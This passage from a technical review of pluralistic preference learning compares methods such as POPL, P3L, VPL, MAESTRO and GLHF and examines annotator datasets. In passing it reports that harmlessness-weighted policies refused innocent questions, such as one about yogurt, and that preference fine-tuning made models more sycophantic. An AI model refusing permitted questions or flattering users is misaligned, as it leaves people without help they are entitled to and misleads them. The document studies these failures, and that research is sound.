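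Kalra and colleagues describe POPL as producing a set of reward functions rather than directly enabling personalisation. This understates what POPL does, since using a user's comparisons to pick a policy for them is a form of personalisation. A designer could also combine the two methods by applying P3L's weighting formula to POPL's reward functions, so that a user's reward function could lie between members of the set.

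### How much identities helped

The main competing method that uses annotator identities is Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Kalra and colleagues describe it, an encoder network takes several comparisons from the same annotator and summarises that person's preferences as a short list of numbers, $z$. A second network scores a segment given $z$, so a single model can give each person a different reward function. The data must show which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not who that annotator is. VPL's known weakness is posterior collapse, in which the model's scores do not depend on $z$ and everybody gets the same reward function.

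Kalra and colleagues compared P3L with VPL and a single reward function, but not with POPL. Their hardest tests use a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, where it can open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch or turn a burner knob. Each simulated user wants one of these tasks done. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out comparisons that the method predicts correctly, and success is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the user's task.

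| Kitchen | Measure | Single reward function | VPL, with identities | P3L, with identities | P3L, without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | Accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 50.4 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| | Success | 0.274 | 0.363 | 0.834 | 0.334 |
| Three tasks | Accuracy (%) | 53.2 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
| | Success | 0.181 | 0.134 | 0.799 | 0.243 |
| Four tasks | Accuracy (%) | 55.3 | 51.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
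| | Success | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.661 | 0.046 |

In all three kitchens, P3L's success rate was at least 0.5 higher with identities than without them. Without identities, P3L did worse than VPL in the two-task and four-task kitchens, even though its accuracy was much higher. The two versions of P3L also summarise segments with different kinds of network layer, which may explain some of the gap between them.

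Identities mattered less in the robot-arm test with four goals. Accuracy was about 93 per cent with or without them, but the average return fell from 31.7 to 28.6 without them.

In the two-task kitchen, the single reward function averaged exactly 50 per cent accuracy in all five runs, which implies that the two users gave opposite answers to every test comparison. If both users labelled every training pair and disagreed on those too, their choices would not have affected PCA. Anonymous P3L still reached 90.4 per cent accuracy after 15 answers from the new user, so it may have learned almost nothing about preferences from the crowd.

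The VPL figures come from a rival's implementation and may understate what VPL can do. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL's encoder produced invalid numbers in the kitchen and humanoid tasks. They call this posterior collapse, although the term usually means that the model's output does not depend on $z$. They fixed the problem by giving the encoder fewer comparisons at a time, and only one in the humanoid task. A single comparison reveals little about a person, while P3L had 250 answers from each user. The results still show that VPL can be difficult to train.

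### Accurate predictions and poor policies

The results for individual users in the three-task kitchen show how little accuracy can reveal about the resulting policy.

| User's task | Accuracy with identities (%) | Success with identities | Accuracy without identities (%) | Success without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 84.4 | 0.528 | 84.4 | 0.702 |
| Kettle | 82.7 | 0.900 | 79.6 | 0.028 |
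| Light switch | 85.3 | 0.970 | 84.0 | 0.000 |

For the user who wanted the light switch flipped, the two versions of P3L differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but one version's policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the other's never did. Both versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the difference in success probably came from the reward functions.

As with chatbots, training can produce behaviour that the reward function scores incorrectly. Suppose a reward function gives more reward as the arm moves towards the switch, but not when the arm flips it. It could still rank most pairs of recorded segments correctly, because in most pairs only one segment goes near the switch. A policy trained on this reward function might hold the arm beside the switch for the whole episode. Kalra and colleagues don't establish whether this happened.

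### One policy for every weighting of named objectives

A designer who already has a reward function for each named objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, only has to cover the trade-offs between the objectives, not discover them. Rewarded Soups, an early method by Ramé and colleagues (2023), trains one language model per objective and averages the models' weights in whatever proportions the user asks for. This covers every trade-off between two objectives with two training runs, but the method doesn't check during training that the averaged models behave well.

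Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train a single language model that reads the user's weighting in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, their method, MAESTRO, draws a weighting $w$, has the model write a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and rewards it with the weighted sum

$$r(x, y, w) = \sum_m w_m\, r_m(x, y)$$

where $r_m$ is the reward function for objective $m$. The designer still has to decide how often to practise each weighting. MAESTRO repeatedly tests the model on a batch of weightings and shifts practice towards the ones on which it scores worst. The result can be a smooth change in behaviour. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some when helpfulness had all the weight, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused when harmlessness had all the weight.

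On prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, MAESTRO's front for harmlessness and helpfulness had a hypervolume of 10.6, compared with 8.8 for Rewarded Soups and 9.5 for Bone Soups, a later version of Rewarded Soups that trains its models on mixtures of the objectives. MAESTRO took 9 GPU-hours to train, while Rewarded Soups took 19 and eleven separate policies, one for each weighting tested, took 102. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the eleven policies. On a summarisation task where the objectives barely conflicted, MAESTRO had almost no advantage in hypervolume, with 1.48 against 1.47 for Bone Soups.

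These fronts are only as reliable as the reward models that score them. On HH-RLHF, policies that gave most of the weight to harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness model rewarded the refusals. When Lee and colleagues scored the replies with different reward models, the new harmlessness model penalised those refusals, but MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods.

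Designers can also learn the reward functions for the objectives from comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) record each comparison with the weighting the annotator used. For example, an annotator might say which of two drives is better if speed counts for 70 per cent and comfort for 30. Mu and colleagues learn a reward function for each objective from these answers and train one policy that takes the weighting as input. They report results close to those of a policy trained on the true rewards, and better ones on an energy-management task and a driving task, so the policy trained on the true rewards was probably not optimal on those two tasks. The method needs far more from annotators than POPL does, because they have to apply a weighting that may not be their own.

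### What a weighted sum leaves out

MAESTRO and Mu and colleagues' method both maximise a weighted sum, which can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose three policies score (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9) for speed and safety. Nothing dominates the middle policy. If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the weighted scores are

$$2+7w, \qquad 5, \qquad 9-7w$$

The first score is at least 5.5 when $w$ is at least a half, and the last is at least 5.5 when $w$ is at most a half, so no weighting selects the middle policy. On a graph, that policy lies below the straight line between the other two, in a non-convex part of the front, meaning one that curves inwards. A policy is called "supported" if some weighting can select it.

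A designer could choose between the two extreme policies by coin toss, which would average (5.5, 5.5) and beat the middle policy on both objectives. Lee and colleagues note that a weighted sum misses nothing important when such mixing is possible. But each drive would still be either reckless or slow, which a passenger who wants a moderately fast and moderately safe drive may not accept.

A method that uses thresholds can find the middle policy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen levels. If safety must be at least 4, the policy that scores (9, 2) is ruled out and the middle policy is the fastest one left. The designer needs to know roughly what scores are achievable, since a threshold of 10 would rule out every policy.

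Like the other methods that use weighted sums, P3L can't represent a user who wants the fastest drive that meets a safety limit, because its reward functions add up directions. Lexicase selection doesn't add scores together, so POPL could keep a compromise like the middle policy.

### Guarantees for known groups

If the data record group membership, a designer can try to guarantee a good result for each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this with one comparison from each user and a list of that user's groups. The groups can overlap, as left-handed people and older people do. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, so the paper's method, GLHF, trains a single policy that takes a user's memberships as input.

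They measure each group's result by its distortion, which is the average value the group would get from its best fixed policy divided by the value it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that policy. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and values lie between 0 and 1, the distortion with unlimited data is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

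for every group. The limit is 1.31 when $\beta = 2$ and 5.0 when $\beta = 10$. It is worse for more reliable choices because people who always pick the option they prefer give no sign of how strongly they prefer it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that ignored groups. That group therefore got about 93 per cent of the value of its best fixed policy with GLHF, compared with about 78 per cent with the other method.

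Even with labels, the main term in the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so getting the same precision for a group with 2 per cent of the population as for one with 50 per cent takes 25 times as many comparisons in total. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can improve on the limit above in the worst case. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the distortion can approach 1.

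### Choosing an approach

| Approach | What the data must record | What a new user provides | Further training for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPL, learning policies | Anonymous comparisons | A few comparisons | None |
| Calibrated ensemble | The split of opinion on pairs | Nothing, or a stated preference | None |
| P3L | Anonymous comparisons, or identities if available | 15 to 250 comparisons in the tests | Reinforcement learning |
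| VPL | Which comparisons share an annotator | A fixed number of comparisons | None if the policy takes $z$ as input |
| MAESTRO | A reward function for each objective | A weighting | None |
| GLHF | Each user's groups | Group membership | None |

A finite set of policies is attractive when mistakes are dangerous, because engineers can test every policy before release. P3L creates a new policy for each user, and each one would need its own safety check. Such a set also suits robots that can't be retrained in a user's home. A finite set is a poor choice if people differ slightly in many ways, because a set that covers all the combinations would be too large to test.

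Shared directions handle that kind of variation better, provided users will answer enough questions and a weighted sum describes what they want. A mixture is preferable if there are only a few types of people and the data show which comparisons came from the same person. It then needs few policies, and it estimates what share of people each policy would serve.

Sometimes everyone must share one policy, as with a robot in a public building. In the earlier handover example, right-handed people scored the right side 9 and the near middle 6, while left-handed people scored the right side 1 and the near middle 6. If 70 per cent of people are right-handed, the right side has the higher average, 6.6 against 6. A rule like MaxMin-RLHF's, which maximises the lowest group's score, chooses the near middle.

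That rule can give too much power to a group that scores everything low. Suppose a third group gives the right side 2 and every other handover 0.5. The lowest score is then 1 for the right side and 0.5 for the near middle, so the rule selects the right side. Compared with the near middle, the third group gains 1.5 points and left-handed people lose 5. The same could happen if a mixture fitted labelling errors as a group. A designer can reduce this risk by measuring how far each group falls short of its own best option, then choosing the handover with the smallest maximum shortfall. The largest shortfall is 8 for the right side and 3 for the near middle, so the designer would choose the near middle.

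## Evidence from real annotators

Every group in the POPL experiments was simulated or, in the language-model test, was a set of instructions. The experimenters set the number of groups at two in advance, but real annotators may not divide neatly into two groups. A small set of policies can serve everyone only if there are few hidden groups or if people fall into a few clusters whose members nearly agree. To check this, researchers need many comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

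### Datasets that record who chose what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains ratings of language models' replies from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then had about six conversations with the models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, they wrote the opening message, rated up to four models' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they rated highest. An anonymous number links each rating to a participant.

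A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has more comparisons per person. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick the best of four replies. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, the dataset used in POPL's language-model test, counting each choice among several replies as one comparison.

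| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Shows who made each comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters because when no two people judge the same replies, as in PRISM, a flexible reward function can satisfy everyone's choices (see the theory section). Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts in PRISM. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed within such clusters, but participants may not have seen the same replies. Community Alignment's shared prompts allow a more direct check for disagreement.

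### Do people fall into a few groups?

Country and demographics explain some disagreement. In PRISM, the model mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than in the whole sample, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings also differed considerably between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences may be chance. In the American sample, when participants chose among four models, no model was the favourite more than 45 per cent of the time it appeared, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Many people would therefore prefer a different model from any single one chosen for everyone, but this could happen without any groups if tastes vary from person to person or from prompt to prompt.

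*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found both differences between demographic groups and a lot of disagreement within each group. In the study, 1,095 Americans and Germans each rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men's toxicity ratings were 18 per cent lower than women's, and Black participants' ratings for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher than White participants'. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

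Ali and colleagues also measured agreement within each demographic using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Demographic labels therefore don't identify hidden groups of the kind POPL assumes. Groups that cut across demographics might still exist, but five replies per person are too few to find them.

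Zhang and colleagues looked more directly for opposing camps. Before building Community Alignment, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four replies to each. Two replies expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices to score them from 0 to 1 on each pair of opposites. In every country, the scores formed one peak near the middle, with many people on each side, rather than two peaks.

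This is evidence against sharply divided camps but not against mildly divided ones. Suppose half the population chose the traditional reply 45 per cent of the time, the balanced one 30 per cent and the secular one 25 per cent, and the other half had the traditional and secular rates swapped. The two halves would have average scores of 0.4 and 0.6. But each person made only about seven choices for each pair of values, so chance would typically move a person's score by about 0.15, and the two peaks would merge into one.

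The strict definition of a hidden group is unrealistic because it requires members to rank everything alike. Two people who agreed on each comparison 95 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of agreeing on all 67 comparisons made by a typical Community Alignment annotator. Almost every annotator would therefore be a separate group under this definition. POPL could still be useful if one policy were good enough for many similar people, but Theorem 1 does not cover policies that are only good enough.

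Some disagreements don't appear in the data because the replies are too similar. Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and replies, had GPT-4o choose the replies closest to a particular value, and trained models on those choices. The trained models expressed the value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. When a language model wrote four deliberately different replies to each prompt, the figure rose to 70–90 per cent for the fine-tuned models. If every reply to a question about grief is secular, a religious annotator and a secular one may make the same choice, which gives POPL no basis for keeping a separate policy for each.

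### What happens when designers keep disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested whether different ways of handling disagreement produce different trained models. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, fine-tuned seven language models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The table gives the average change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
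|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each reply | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their result supports using everybody's ratings, but averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them separate. The benefit may therefore have come from collecting several opinions about each reply rather than preserving minority views. The last method also had much less data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of replies.

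Each version of the data produced one policy for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show that separate policies would help. Who the annotators were mattered less than how their ratings were treated. Models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

### Four sources of disagreement

People may disagree because they have different values, understand a question differently, know different things, or make mistakes. POPL treats every comparison as an objective, whatever the reason for the choice.

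POPL is designed for people whose values differ. A person's values affect many of their choices, so a policy that matches some of those choices is likely to match others. But if values vary from person to person, few comparisons support each policy. A typical Community Alignment annotator supplied 0.03 per cent of the data. Suppose a policy suits only that person, and the search selects it only when one of their comparisons comes first. In a population of 1,000 policies, it has about a 25 per cent chance of surviving one generation. POPL can therefore protect only preferences that many people share.

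People can also read a question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Separate policies for the two dates would be a poor solution, because the same person might mean one date in a conversation about Malaya and the other in a conversation about Sabah. An answer that gave both dates would suit everyone.

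Chua and colleagues studied how often more than one answer is acceptable. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three replies to each of 107 prompts about contested local issues, with three people judging each prompt. They marked every reply as acceptable or not and explained why. On 79 per cent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the replies, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a reply that most of its judges accepted.

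That percentage is weak evidence, because participants accepted 65 per cent of the replies they saw, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have met the same test. Their written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted a reply that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. If an annotator had to choose between two such replies, POPL would treat the choice as an objective even if the annotator found both acceptable.

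Differences in expertise need a different response. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators know that a medical reply recommends a dangerous dose, while the others prefer it because it is clearer. POPL might keep a reward function that matches the experts' choices, which is an advantage over fitting a single reward. But a user who didn't know about the danger would probably choose the clearer replies too, and POPL would then favour such replies for that user even when the dose is dangerous. Cautious scoring might not help either, because the 10th percentile wouldn't reflect low scores from only 5 per cent of the reward functions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite earlier methods that model annotators' expertise, but note that these generally need a way to tell the annotators apart.

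Mistakes and passing moods also matter, because people are not very consistent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models, then asked them to rate and rank the conversations. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time, although both judgements concerned the same conversations. As explained earlier, POPL can't distinguish choices caused by mistakes or passing moods from those of a small group.

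Better records would help a designer to tell the four sources apart.

| Source | Evidence for it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A person makes similar choices across many prompts | Offer different policies |
| Readings | People's explanations refer to different questions | Ask what the user means, or cover both readings |
| Expertise | The choice depends on a fact that experts can check | Follow the better-informed annotators |
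| Mistakes | A person changes their answer when asked again | Average them out |

Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44 per cent of its comparisons, which could help to identify different readings.

### Testing the set on people it has not seen

Datasets with identities allow researchers to train POPL on anonymous comparisons, then check whether it serves real individuals. With Community Alignment, the test could work as follows:

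1. Set aside a few hundred annotators, and remove the identities from everyone else's comparisons.
2. Run POPL on the anonymous comparisons to get a set of reward functions.
3. Divide each held-out person's comparisons by conversation, with about 20 for choosing a reward function and 47 for testing it. None of the test prompts should appear in the training data.
4. Choose the reward function that passes the most of the 20, and count how many of the 47 it passes.
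5. Repeat the last step with a random ensemble of the same size.

Researchers could make the random ensemble by fitting one reward function to all the training data, then adding different noise to the last layer of each copy until the copies disagreed with each other as often as POPL's members do. If POPL did no better than this ensemble, lexicase selection would have added nothing beyond random variety. The ensembles need to be the same size because a larger one gives each person more options.

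A second check would choose each person's reward function using a stranger's 20 comparisons. If this worked as well as using the person's own, the selection would be finding reward functions that are better for everyone rather than ones that suit particular people. Researchers should also include a single reward function fitted to all the data, and a method that uses identities in training, to measure how much worse the results are without identities.

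The average result could hide people whom the set serves badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the general problem with two equal groups, in which 80 and 20 per cent of people choose the first option. A model that swapped these figures would still predict the overall split of 50 per cent exactly. The POPL test should therefore also report results for the worst-served people. With 47 comparisons, a person's accuracy has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the lowest-scoring tenth would score at least nine points below average even if the set served everyone equally well. Comparing this tenth with the lowest-scoring tenth under the random ensemble would help to show whether the set serves these people badly or they scored low by chance.

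Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report no such test with real annotators' identities and no deployed use of POPL. PRISM-X comes closer, though it used identities in training and did not test a Pareto-optimal set. Its four models were a standard Llama model with eight billion parameters, the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, a personalised version that also learned a short code for each participant, and a Llama model whose prompt described the participant. Participants didn't know which model was which. Using real people was important because GPT-4o, playing each participant, picked that person's favourite only 40 per cent of the time after reading the same conversations.

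On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the standard one, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Three-quarters of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences together, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. Changes in people's wishes over the two years between the studies probably don't explain why personalisation added so little, because 92 per cent agreed that their original description of what they wanted from AI still applied. PRISM's short records and similar replies may have left little to learn about each person. The result is still discouraging for POPL, which would have to find differences between people in the same data without knowing who made each choice.

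### Catering to prejudice

A set of policies that served each person well could still do harm. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call for safeguards and continual audits because of the risk of reinforcing prejudice. Suppose some annotators consistently prefer rankings of job applicants that put people with foreign names last. Their comparisons don't conflict with one another, so POPL may keep a policy that matches them, and catering would give that policy to an employer with the same prejudice. A single policy trained on everyone's choices might have followed the majority instead. The designer chooses the policy using only the employer's comparisons, even though the applicants suffer the harm.

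People's choices can also go against their own interests. In the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence that these can be harmful. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after controlling for length.

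One reply to the objection about prejudice is that choosing a single policy also favours some people over others, because training on pooled preferences is already a form of voting, as An and Du point out. Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of PRISM participants, let each sample choose one model by average rating, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Samples of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher, but non-white participants rated lower, than the models chosen by representative samples of 100 Americans.

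This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single policy is neutral, but it doesn't justify offering a discriminatory one. A designer can keep several policies and still apply the same limits to all of them. In the hiring example, the designer could change only the applicants' names and remove any policy whose rankings changed. This would remove policies for what they do rather than for being unpopular. Somebody would still have to decide which limits to apply, and the annotators' preferences can't settle that.

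Annotator records would also let a designer check whose best policy the limits removed, and whether any remaining policy served those people nearly as well. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit the population a model should represent, rather than assuming that everyone in a demographic thinks alike.
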